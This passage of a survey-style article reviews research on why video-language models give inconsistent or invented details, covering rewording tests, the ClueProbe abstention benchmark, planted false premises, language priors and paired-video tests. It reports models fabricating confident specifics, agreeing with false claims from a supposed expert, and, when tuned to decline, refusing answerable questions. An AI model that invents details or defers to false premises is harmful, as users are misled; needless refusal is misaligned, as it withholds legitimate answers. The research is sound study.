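On clips that averaged about 30 seconds and showed everyday activities, the models gave matching answers to reworded questions in 62 to 89 percent of cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 86 percent and GPT-4o 74 percent. Answers matched more often when the rewording replaced words than when it changed the sentence structure.

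Video-ChatGPT had the highest score for consistency under rewording, 89 percent, but it had located only 14 percent of the events correctly. When Jung and colleagues moved the events to other points in the videos, it correctly located only 9 percent of those it had found before. Its answers were stable under rewording partly because they depended so little on the video.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If a rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy is still 70 percent, but 20 answers have changed. *VideoNet* found a similar effect with yes-or-no questions about actions in video. Small changes to the prompt sharply shifted the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on clips that showed the action and on clips that did not, but had little effect on overall accuracy. The researchers suspect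 the models were not confident in their answers.

Sometimes accuracy changes too. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) compares visual queries about videos with text queries. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning barely moved Gemini's score on visual queries, from 0.307 to 0.306, but lowered Kimi K2.6's from 0.334 to 0.256. The paper calls the effect on the gap between visual and text scores minimal, which is fair for Gemini, but Kimi lost almost a quarter of its visual score.

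Several studies of still images found similar instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems on images of tissue samples and found that rewording changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 models and found that simple rewording, such as turning a question into an instruction, caused fewer problems than changes that reversed the expected answer. Long-winded rewordings and antonyms caused the most problems.

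Jing and colleagues tested models with logically equivalent questions, which is a stricter standard than similar wording. Each image has two questions, and the answer to one determines the answer to the other. For example, one model gave the contradictory answers that a batter had hit the ball and that the ball was flying towards him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got both questions right for about 46 percent of the images and both wrong for about 16 percent. It gave contradictory answers for the remaining 38 percent, getting one right and the other wrong. A small model that the researchers had trained to give consistent answers got both right for 67 percent and gave contradictory answers for 27 percent.

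Models also give inconsistent answers when the input is only text. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, using greedy decoding and checking that each rewording kept the meaning. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 47 percent of the questions got conflicting results across wordings.

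On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3 percent correctly in the original wording. Its most common result across all wordings was correct for 52.7 percent of the questions. Yet for 16.5 percent, the result for the original wording differed from the most common one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, 15 to 30 percent of multiple-choice questions received at least two different answers across six wordings.

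These text results suggest that some of the inconsistency in video descriptions could come from the language model, even if the visual tokens are clear. They don't show how much, because the questions tested memory of facts rather than vision, which a question about a jacket would test.

None of these studies measures how often a video-language model changes the colour of a garment or the name of an object or place when a user rewords the request. Measuring this rate would require many clips with known details, several rewordings of each request, and separate counts of changes in colours, objects and places.

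The closest figure for attributes comes from a different kind of test. *From Plausible to Grounded* (Quan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether Qwen3-VL-8B got the supporting details right when it correctly described a relation, such as a person holding an object. When the model got the relation right, it got a supporting attribute right only 59.7 percent of the time. When it got both right, it was also right about whether the object existed 78.3 percent of the time.

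A model can get a relation right and an attribute wrong without contradicting itself. For example, it can correctly say that a woman is holding a cup but give the wrong colour for her jacket. If it also denies that there is a cup, it contradicts itself. The test began with 200 samples and the model got the relation right in 36.6 percent of them, so the figure for attributes is based on only about 73 samples and the figure for existence on about 44.

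### Asking for more detail

An answer can reasonably get longer when the user asks for more detail, so a change in length is not an inconsistency. It matters more whether the added claims are as reliable as those in a short answer. Even if the error rate stays at 25 percent, a description with 16 claims has four errors, while one with eight has two.

There is some evidence that the error rate also rises with caption length. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Captioner*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write detailed captions without a length limit. The longer captions captured more fine details, but a larger share of their details were wrong. This result is a correlation, not an experiment comparing short and long requests, so the longer captions may belong to busier clips, which are harder to describe. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video generator trained on detailed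 captions, also says that attempts to add detail often increase hallucination.

In a later test, the GDELT Project gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a 30-minute American news broadcast in which a box of Lipton soup briefly appears. The model did not list Lipton when asked for every logo or for American products. When asked directly about the soup, the model found it and suggested asking for all visible brand names on products.

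The testers then asked for every visible brand name, including any that appeared briefly in the background. The new list included Lipton, a box of Sysco mayonnaise behind it and a bakery sign that was only partly visible. It also included a JPMorgan Chase logo that was not in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a higher image resolution, listed the same false logo at the same two timestamps. But its table repeats much of the earlier list line for line, so it may not have been an independent reading.

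The new request also changed the meaning, because a brand name printed on a box is not necessarily a logo, so the test can't separate the effect of asking for more from the effect of asking for something different. A better experiment would give the same model the same clips with a short request and a detailed one, then compare the details that appear in both answers. If the short answer has "tea" where the long one has "coffee", the extra length has changed an existing detail as well as adding new ones.

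### Later questions in the same conversation

A follow-up question can bring out something an earlier answer missed. In the test with the Russian news clip, Gemini 1.5 Pro listed the public figures in the video as Putin, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, but left out Donald Trump. When the testers asked about Trump directly, it correctly described his appearance in detail. So the omission doesn't show that the model's input lacked the visual information.

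A follow-up question can also correct an error. When the GDELT testers asked where the JPMorgan logo was, the model withdrew its false claim about the logo and correctly reported that the screen behind the president read "JOBS FOR AMERICANS". But when they asked it to check the whole table for other mistakes, it hallucinated one, apologising for listing the logo of KGO, a television station that had never appeared in the table.

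The model's explanation for the JPMorgan error was that its training data often linked presidential briefings on the economy with large banks. The testers noted that this explanation might be only a plausible string of words. In the earlier case of the two spray bottles, by contrast, ChatGPT replaced the correct scent with a wrong one after a follow-up question. That question named the wrong scent, so the case also involved the separate problem of false details planted in questions.

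Jung and colleagues tested follow-up questions more systematically. After a model correctly located an event, they asked it whether the event happened during the period it had just named. They also asked about parts of the event, such as whether a girl was outdoors. Guessing, or always saying "yes", would score about 50 percent. The table gives results for the same set of short clips.

| Model | Right about the whole event | Right about its parts |
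|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.8 percent | 70.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 percent | 71.3 percent |
| Video-LLaVA | 52.8 percent | 50.0 percent |
| TimeChat | 45.9 percent | 51.2 percent |
| Video-ChatGPT | 44.8 percent | 50.0 percent |

The three open models did about as well as guessing, even though the test used only events they had located correctly. The questions about parts cover people, actions and places, but the scores combine them, so there is no separate rate for scene errors.

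Asking a model to describe the video before answering did not reliably help. It raised TimeChat's score on whole events from 45.9 to 59.9 percent, but lowered the share of events that another model, Video-LLaMA, located correctly, from 14.2 to 7.7 percent.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it much more accurate. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) uses MM-R³, a test that includes reworded questions about still images. For each question, the paper's method makes a few small adjustments to the model, without using the correct answer, so that its answers to the different wordings become more alike.

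| Model | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 49.2 to 85.2 percent | 42.9 to 44.7 percent |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.8 to 93.6 percent | 66.7 to 72.1 percent |

After the adjustment, LLaVA-NeXT's consistency rose by 36 points, but its accuracy rose by less than two. A user who reworded a question would usually get the same answer, but that answer would still be wrong more than half the time.

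Agreement between different models can be just as misleading. Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, gave three models 178 two-choice questions about videos that contradict common expectations. All three gave the same answer to 65.2 percent of the questions, and 85.3 percent of those answers were wrong. The models were probably all biased toward what usually happens, so asking another model would often have produced the same mistake.

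Ren and Chandra built these questions to expose shared errors, so 85.3 percent is not an estimate for ordinary footage. On 333 control questions with clearly visible evidence, unanimous answers were wrong 31.2 percent of the time. Automatic detectors can still use disagreement as a warning sign, but they will miss errors on which every answer agrees.

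## Asking about details the video does not show

Repeated questions can show that a model's answer is unstable, but not whether the model had any visual evidence for it. Suppose the cup in the invented clip has a lid and no tag, and the model's answer is still that the woman is drinking coffee. The model may have misread the image, for example by mistaking a shadow on the lid for a coffee stain. Or it may have recognized the closed cup correctly but not accounted for the fact that its contents aren't visible. A better encoder or more frames would help with the first problem but not the second.

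Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, built a test called ClueProbe to tell these two failures apart. (They are not the team behind VCapsBench.)

### Three levels of evidence

ClueProbe has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips, which last 3 to 60 seconds, with a median of 31. Half the clips show household activities filmed by another person, and half come from cameras that people wore during everyday tasks. Annotators sorted the questions by how much of the answer the video provides:

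| Level | What the clip provides | Right response | Questions | The invented clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | The answer | A definite answer | 661 | A tea tag hangs over the rim |
| Guessable | A visible clue that leaves a few candidates | A guess that admits uncertainty | 429 | The cup has a lid, but a torn tea bag wrapper lies beside it |
| Unanswerable | Nothing that favours one answer | Abstention | 631 | The cup has a lid and there is no clue |

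In one Guessable question, the video shows only the neck of an instrument and fingers pressing its strings, so the instrument could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele. One Unanswerable question asks for the hair colour of the person wearing the camera. Two annotators independently labelled 60 questions and agreed on the level of 57.

Ten models answered every question under two prompts. The plain prompt asks for an answer based only on the video and ends with "Give a brief and direct answer." The three-way prompt tells the model to answer directly if the evidence is sufficient, to give a clearly uncertain guess if it supports only a guess, and otherwise to reply that the video doesn't settle the question. An LLM judge classified each response as an answer, a guess or a refusal, and separately checked its content.

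The table shows results for five of the models under the plain prompt. A "sound guess" is one that admits uncertainty and fits the clue.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Guessable: sound guess | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 97.7 percent | 3.3 percent | 47.9 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7 percent | 2.1 percent | 39.4 percent | 15.8 percent |
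| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.4 percent | 1.6 percent | 23.4 percent | 7.1 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.6 percent | 0.0 percent | 10.6 percent | 9.6 percent |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 86.2 percent | 0.7 percent | 5.1 percent | 0.3 percent |

The two commercial models almost always got visible details right, but they gave a specific answer to more than half of the questions that the video could not settle. On Guessable questions, the ten models reached an answer that fitted the clue 76.8 percent of the time on average, but they stated it as a guess only 1.1 percent of the time, so a user would have read "a guitar" where the video supported only "probably a guitar". The two commercial models may not be their makers' strongest. *GPT-5.6 The System Card* describes Terra as a cheaper model below the flagship in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family.

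Some of this may be due to the plain prompt, since a request for a brief and direct answer discourages a phrase like "probably, but I can't see the body of the instrument". The three-way prompt removes that excuse, and most models then declined far more often. They also declined questions for which the video held a useful clue:

| Model, three-way prompt | Guessable: sound guess | Guessable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
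|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 49.8 percent | 19.6 percent | 78.0 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3 percent | 34.8 percent | 86.2 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.3 percent | 23.8 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.6 percent | 51.3 percent | 86.8 percent |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 1.9 percent | 59.7 percent | 87.8 percent |

When a model does hedge, its answer is less likely to be right. Under this prompt, 92.3 percent of GPT-6.1 Terra's definite answers to Answerable and Guessable questions were right, compared with 65.5 percent of its guesses.

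### Measuring whether the response fits the evidence

Zhang and colleagues summarise each model's behaviour in a single score, evidence sensitivity:

ES = 100 × I(L; R) / H(L).

L is the level of the question, which reflects how much the video showed, and R is the type of response (an answer, a guess or a refusal to answer). H(L) is the uncertainty about the level before seeing the response type, and I(L; R), the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that the response type removes. The score is 0 if a model responds in the same way at every level, and 100 if each level always gets its own type of response.

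With pₖ as the share of questions at level k, the uncertainty is

H(L) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

which is 1.561 bits for ClueProbe's mix of questions. A model that answered every Answerable question and declined all the others would remove 0.961 bits, because its refusals wouldn't distinguish a partial clue from no clue at all. Its score would be 0.961 / 1.561, or 61.6 percent, and a model can exceed that only by guessing.

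No model scored above 18.2 under the plain prompt. Scores under the three-way prompt ranged from 10.8 to 44.9, with GPT-6.1 Terra scoring highest. The formula measures only how closely response types follow levels, not whether each level gets the right type. A model that declined every Answerable question and answered all the rest would also score 61.6, so the score means little without the accuracy figures.

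### Missing, blank and swapped clips

Both commercial models declined to answer Unanswerable questions less often when they received no video. GPT-6.1 Terra's refusal rate fell from 47.9 to 5.2 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 39.4 to 15.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues infer that these models decline after inspecting a video that lacks the answer, and that a lack of evidence alone doesn't have the same effect.

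They also replaced the video for about 200 Answerable questions with either ten seconds of black frames or an unrelated clip, so the right response in both cases is to decline to answer.

| Model | Blank, plain prompt | Blank, three-way prompt | Swapped, plain prompt | Swapped, three-way prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.0 percent | 100.0 percent | 58.9 percent | 95.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0 percent | 98.0 percent | 66.8 percent | 95.4 percent |
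| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5 percent | 99.5 percent | 20.3 percent | 95.9 percent |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.0 percent | 85.4 percent | 0.0 percent | 88.8 percent |

Under the plain prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B said that a musician was playing a guitar whether it received the right clip, a black one, an unrelated one or none. The answer happened to be right, so an ordinary accuracy test would have counted it as evidence that the model saw the guitar. The commercial models declined 43 to 73 percent of the questions about black frames but only 27 to 40 percent of a sample of Unanswerable questions about normal footage. A test that blanks the video can therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be when asked about something hidden in a real recording, such as the contents of a closed cup.

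Models behave similarly with still images. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, such as X-rays, number plates and birds, and sent them to models without the pictures. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 percent. ClueProbe's plain prompt contains a similar instruction, which may help explain why so few models mentioned that the video was missing.

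The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate in one answer and a crowd size of exactly 98 in another. When asked for the language of a newspaper, it answered Spanish and named two mastheads, but at a lower reasoning setting it answered Chinese. Another LLM judge, GPT-5, identified the mirages, and its instructions would also have classed a confident reply that described no picture as a mirage. The examples suggest that this flaw in the instructions is minor. The same models detected a missing image more often in the companies' own apps, but not when the user's message stated that it had one attachment.

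Those 200 questions concern still images, so the 60 percent is not a rate for video. In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures or frames from six existing benchmarks, two of which, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, use video. Across the six, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. Random guessing accounts for part of that. A model that scores 75 percent on four-option questions with the video would score about 25 percent by guessing, which is a third of its normal score. The rest comes from the wording of the questions, general knowledge and possibly test questions that leaked into the training data.

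### False details planted in the question

A question can itself supply a detail that the video doesn't show. In ClueProbe, some versions of a question suggest a wrong answer, as in "Is it an accordion?" for a clip of a guitar. Others presuppose an event that never happened, by asking, for example, which instrument the musician keeps playing after the lamp goes out. These are the results under the plain prompt:

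| Model | Accepts a wrong answer that the video rules out | Adopts a wrong answer that the video can't settle | Accepts an invented event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.0 percent | 6.1 percent | 46.7 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0 percent | 11.0 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.5 percent | 19.0 percent | 19.1 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 31.0 percent | 73.0 percent | 37.5 percent |
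| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 29.6 percent | 70.7 percent | 31.0 percent |

The question "Is she drinking coffee?" would rarely mislead the two commercial models if the tea tag were visible. The small open models would often agree that it was coffee if the cup had a lid. The results for invented events are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B never declined these questions, so when it didn't accept the event, it must have either corrected it or passed over it. A one-word answer such as "guitar" passes over the event because it doesn't mention the lamp. GPT-6.1 Terra's high rate of accepting invented events could therefore partly reflect its use of fuller sentences that repeat the premise. But its rate hardly changed under the three-way prompt (46.2 percent), while Gemini's fell to 13.1 percent.

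The user's confidence mattered much less than content. Telling the models that the video clearly showed the answer did not make them noticeably less willing to decline. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, found that models agreed with false claims much more often when a supposed video expert made them. The test changed one detail in a true statement, such as a glass object becoming a wooden one, and asked the model whether the expert's observation was true. For changed objects and attributes, people rejected 85.0 percent of the false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.2 percent, GPT-5-nano 52.0 percent and the largest Qwen3-VL 40.9 percent. A model that always agreed would reject none of them, and one that guessed at random would reject about 50 percent.

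Every scored claim in that experiment was false, so an ordinary tendency to say yes would lower the score just as deference to an expert would. Training to follow instructions may also lower it, since Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8 percent of all the false claims before that training and 29.1 percent after it.

Other tests plant details in multiple-choice questions. For some of the deceptive questions in VMDT, Potter and colleagues swapped in an object that the clip doesn't contain. A question about where a blue metal sphere was relative to a yellow rubber one might ask about a green metal cube instead, making "Not applicable to the video" the right choice. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) sorted false premises into thirteen subtypes by the ability needed to spot them. They found that multimodal models still struggled with questions containing false premises, but that training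 on such questions helped significantly.

### Hidden, illegible and out-of-time details

ClueProbe also records why an answer is missing. The detail may be outside the frame or behind something (a gap of space), in view but too small or blurred to make out (legibility), or before or after the clip (time). These are the shares of Unanswerable questions that four models declined:

| Model and prompt | Space | Legibility | Time |
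|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | 57.1 percent | 39.4 percent | 44.8 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | 50.8 percent | 20.8 percent | 45.9 percent |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, three-way | 84.1 percent | 65.3 percent | 85.3 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three-way | 91.9 percent | 75.5 percent | 91.8 percent |
| InternVL3.5-8B, three-way | 24.7 percent | 56.0 percent | 13.6 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, three-way | 35.9 percent | 59.1 percent | 17.9 percent |

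Zhang and colleagues emphasise questions about times outside the clip, which seven of the eight open models declined least often under the three-way prompt. A blurred label is at least visible in the frames, but nothing in a clip marks what happened before it began. The commercial models were instead least likely to decline when the detail was in view but illegible, which is the closest of the three cases to a tea tag a few pixels wide. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered almost four in five of these questions under the plain prompt.

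Models also gave unsupported answers when asked why something happened. One silent clip shows a woman standing by a stove with her arms crossed, and nothing in it explains why. Under the plain prompt, eight of the ten models gave a definite reason, such as waiting for food or supervising the person with the camera. Every model declined "why" questions less often than other Unanswerable ones, by 3 to 61 percentage points.

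### How a language prior fills the gap

A simple rule for combining expectations with evidence, borrowed from probability theory, shows how a language prior can produce a wrong drink:

odds after watching = odds before watching × strength of the visual evidence.

Suppose a model expects a paper cup in a lobby to hold coffee three times as often as tea. A dim view of the cup that favours tea by two to one leaves coffee ahead by three to two, or 0.6 to 0.4 as in the earlier example. A clear view of the tag might favour tea by thirty to one, putting tea ahead by ten to one. If the cup has a lid, the evidence favours neither drink and coffee stays ahead by three to one. The numbers are invented, and language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it explains why the same prior can be harmless in one clip and decisive in another. In the same way, a seated traveller with a suitcase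 could lead a model to describe an unclear lobby as an airport lounge.

ClueProbe gives a rough estimate of how often models can answer correctly from prior knowledge alone. Without the video, the ten models still answered 23.8 to 42.2 percent of the Answerable questions correctly. When asked how long someone in a clip would boil some greens, six models gave reasonable cooking times between one and ten minutes, although the clip gave no indication of the time.

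Sethuraman and colleagues tested the prior more directly with cooking videos, in which the order of steps is easy to predict. They rearranged the steps, replaced the video with black frames or substituted an unrelated clip, and asked which action came first or last, or in what order the actions occurred. Across the six models, 56 to 70 percent of errors were the answer that normal cooking order would suggest, compared with 2.6 percent of people's errors. If a question has three wrong options, a third of random errors would be the predictable one. In 56.8 percent of cases, GPT-5-nano recognised that the question couldn't be answered from a ten-second black clip. The other five models did so in 9.3 to 18.1 percent.

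The prior may have more influence when a model writes freely. In another test, the researchers cut a meaningful action out of a video and presented the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence of remaining actions from four options 70 percent of the time, but only 38 percent of its written summaries passed a check that they didn't include content missing from the shortened video. People scored 82 percent on the multiple-choice task and 78 percent on the summaries.

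### Why answering scores better than abstaining

A prior explains which word a model gives when the video doesn't show the answer, but not why the model answers at all instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this guessing partly to grading. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model whose best guess is right with probability p scores p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy even when p is tiny.

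A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of two points for a wrong answer, answering would beat abstaining only if the answer had more than a two-thirds chance of being correct. Saying "coffee" at a probability of 0.6 would lose 0.2 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

Few tests penalise a wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations of language models and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Some scores for video descriptions have the same flaw. In VCapsBench, for example, leaving out the colour of a jacket lowers the accuracy score as much as getting it wrong, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

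Kalai and colleagues also argue that learning to predict the next word creates errors about facts that are not repeated in the training data, even when the text contains no mistakes. Their argument concerns language models in general, and neither work measures how much grading contributes to wrong details in video descriptions. But if training rewards guessing, different training should be able to reduce the guessing.

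### Training a model to guess openly

Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B. They wrote 546 training questions about other household videos and fine-tuned two copies of the model, training each a little further on these examples. Both copies learned to answer the Answerable questions and decline the Unanswerable ones. The only difference was in the 147 Guessable questions, which one copy learned to decline and the other learned to answer in the form "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. They kept the vision encoder fixed, so any improvement had to come from how the language model used the visual tokens it already received. The table gives results on ClueProbe under the three-way prompt.

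| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Guessable: sound guess | Guessable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.3 percent | 2.7 percent | 1.6 percent | 51.3 percent | 86.8 percent |
| Trained to decline | 79.9 percent | 15.7 percent | 0.0 percent | 91.6 percent | 99.2 percent |
| Trained to guess | 84.4 percent | 2.1 percent | 40.4 percent | 30.8 percent | 87.3 percent |
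| Trained to guess, with both prompts | 88.0 percent | 1.1 percent | 50.2 percent | 17.5 percent | 80.2 percent |

Training the model to decline made it reject questions that the video answered. Training it to guess raised its rate of sound guesses from 1.6 to 40.4 percent without more false refusals, though it now hedged some answers it could have stated outright. The model trained to guess also guessed more on first-person footage, which the training videos did not include, and on 300 questions from another dataset about what a person would do next. On those 300 questions, the share of guesses rose from 1.3 to 73.7 percent, and about a third of the guesses were right. Putting three worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model raised the rate of sound guesses on ClueProbe only to 9.3 percent and made the model decline fewer Unanswerable questions.

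How often the model trained to guess did so depended on the prompt. Under the plain prompt, it guessed soundly on only 11.7 percent of Guessable questions. Training with both prompts raised this to 37.9 percent, but the resulting model declined only 63.5 percent of questions about black clips, down from 99.5 percent before fine-tuning. It also adopted planted wrong answers to Unanswerable questions more often (46 percent, up from 28), although it usually stated them as guesses. The training data contained neither black clips nor planted answers, so adding some of each might fix both problems.

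### Does judgment fail rather than perception?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all ten models can detect the evidence but misjudge whether it is sufficient. Removing the video cut every model's accuracy on Answerable questions by at least 49.6 percentage points. On the 178 of these questions that no model could answer without the video, accuracy with it was 75.3 to 97.2 percent. The models also accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones. Fine-tuning the language model was enough to produce sound guesses, so the researchers argue that the models needed training rather than a better encoder.

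*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) independently supports part of this. It contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tests. In each pair, one version shows enough to answer the question and the other doesn't, for example because a wall hides a collision. A model's score is its accuracy on the answerable versions multiplied by how much more often it abstains on the unanswerable ones. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the best of 16 models scored 0.292 out of 1. When the prompt explicitly allowed models to say "I don't know", the best score was 0.568, and most models' accuracy barely changed. The models also noticed impossible questions, such as one about the weight of a colour, about four times as often as they noticed missing visual evidence. In three open models, internal signals distinguished answerable from unanswerable cases even when the models' answers did not.

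Telling models to flag unanswerable questions doesn't help every model. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) reports little or no improvement from this instruction in older open models.

The conclusion about perception is less secure because ClueProbe's test for it is easy to pass. A model passes if the video clearly improves its answers. Qwen3-VL-2B passed even though it got about one Answerable question in six wrong and accepted 31 percent of the wrong suggestions that the video ruled out. The clips are also short. GPT-6.1 Terra received one frame per second, up to 32, so even in a one-minute clip the frames were only about two seconds apart. In an hour of footage, a model could easily miss the evidence.

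Annotators chose questions with one clearly identified target, so the questions aren't a random sample of what people ask or of what a free description mentions. At least one model could answer 483 of the 661 Answerable questions without the video, but the results for the other 178 show that this doesn't account for the high accuracy. The LLM judge, which read only text, is a smaller concern. It agreed with a human on the type of 195 out of 200 responses and on the content of 88 out of 95, and errors of that size can't explain a gap between 97.7 percent correct answers and 47.9 percent refusals.

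Another possible explanation for the fine-tuning result is that the model learned partly from the wording of questions which ones tend to call for a guess. After training with the three-way prompt, it still declined 95 percent of questions about black clips, but those were Answerable questions. Asking it the Guessable questions without their videos would be a better check, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

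Models clearly do misperceive some details. Sethuraman and colleagues asked eight models to identify simple camera movements from six options. People were right 98 percent of the time, while the models were right 13.7 to 24.3 percent of the time, close to the 16.7 percent expected from random guessing. ClueProbe's diagnosis fits a model that labels the drink in a closed cup "coffee". It is weaker evidence about a model that does so with a tea tag in plain view, since that model may have misread the tag or given more weight to its prior.

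## Changing the picture, the sound or the surrounding footage

When a model calls tea coffee with the tag in plain view, the answer alone doesn't show whether it depended on the picture. A controlled change can show this. Suppose someone films the invented clip twice, first with tea and then with coffee, keeping the woman, the lobby and the camera position the same. A model that uses the picture will answer "tea" for the first version and "coffee" for the second. A model that answers "coffee" both times gets one version right, but its answer doesn't depend on the drink.

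Researchers also run the reverse test, in which they leave the detail alone and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the sharpness of the picture, a caption or the soundtrack. A good answer should then stay the same. (The blank and swapped clips in ClueProbe went further and removed the evidence altogether.)

Some answers change for trivial reasons, such as which frames the model is shown, so either test needs a baseline. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 786 questions about short videos, first with evenly spaced frames and then with the same number of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy was 74 percent both times, but 18 right answers became wrong and 19 wrong answers became right. If an experiment changes fewer than about 5 percent of a model's answers, the choice of frames alone might explain the difference.

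### Two versions of the same scene

*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VidPair-Halluc, a set of 1,000 pairs of 15-second AI-generated videos with closely matched backgrounds. A language model writes a three-sentence story with a gap that can be filled in two ways, such as a woman choosing a dress or folding it. An image generator draws the scene, an editing model changes the detail, and a video generator animates both versions. About a third of the test concerns time, and in those pairs the second video runs in reverse.

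To check the backgrounds, the researchers used an image model to compare the opening frames of matching segments. Pairs that differed in an object or action had an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. Reviewers also removed pairs whose backgrounds diverged.

For yes-or-no questions, the main score combines the share of questions a model answers correctly for both videos in a pair and the share of videos for which it answers every question correctly. Each video has about two such questions, so random guessing would score roughly 25 percent.

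| Model | Yes-or-no, combined score | Multiple choice, all questions about a video right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 percent | 43.4 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.7 percent | 42.9 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.8 percent | 39.7 percent |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.3 percent | 45.3 percent |
| GPT-4o | 27.0 percent | 38.1 percent |
| People | 74.3 percent | 79.7 percent |

On yes-or-no questions, three of the four commercial models scored little better than chance. GPT-5-mini had the best multiple-choice score, so an inability to see the details can't fully explain its poor yes-or-no results. People also failed about a quarter of the yes-or-no test, which suggests that some of the generated pairs are ambiguous or hard to tell apart. The scores combine ten kinds of detail, with no separate rate for colours or objects.

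Huang and colleagues argue that matched backgrounds make the task harder, because most models scored lower on their benchmark than on VidHalluc, whose paired clips look different. But the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, and VidHalluc uses real footage. To isolate the effect of the background, an experiment would have to make the same foreground change in both matched and unmatched scenes.

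In *VidLBEval*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) matched each existing video in their collection with the most similar one and used GPT-4 to write a multiple-choice question that applied to both but had different answers. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, got 92.8 percent of these pairs right, and the small open model VideoLLaVA got 53.6 percent.

The paper also reports how often a model gave the same answer for both videos when at least one answer was wrong. The figures are 34.3 percent for GPT-4V and 47.1 percent for VideoLLaVA. The paper describes this as a count over the whole dataset, but GPT-4V's two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the 34.3 percent must be a share of the failed pairs. On that reading, the models gave different answers for the two videos in most failed pairs.

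When the second video was a noisy copy of the first, VideoLLaVA gave the same answer for both in 69.8 percent of its failures, and GPT-4V did so in 9.9 percent of its failures. VideoLLaVA, the older open model, seems to have relied more on the question when noise obscured the picture.

VidLBEval also has 1,174 questions with misleading yes-or-no follow-ups. When GPT-4V answered the original question correctly, it passed the follow-up test 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent for the best model, VideoGPT+. Guessing on a single follow-up would succeed half the time, so either the wording led models to the wrong answer or they had to get several follow-ups right. Either way, a correct first answer was weak evidence that the model understood the scene well.

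### Inserting a clip from another video

Suppose an editor inserts a shot of an aeroplane taking off into the middle of the invented clip. A model might then describe the hotel lobby as an airport lounge, or leave out the aeroplane, to make the description a single story. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this preference for a coherent story over the visual evidence a "narrative prior".

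Researchers inserted a clip from another video at the start, middle or end of each of 1,000 videos of everyday activities. The clip's similarity to the surrounding footage was high, medium or low, which gave nine versions of each video. An LLM judge split each model's description into events and compared them with a reference.

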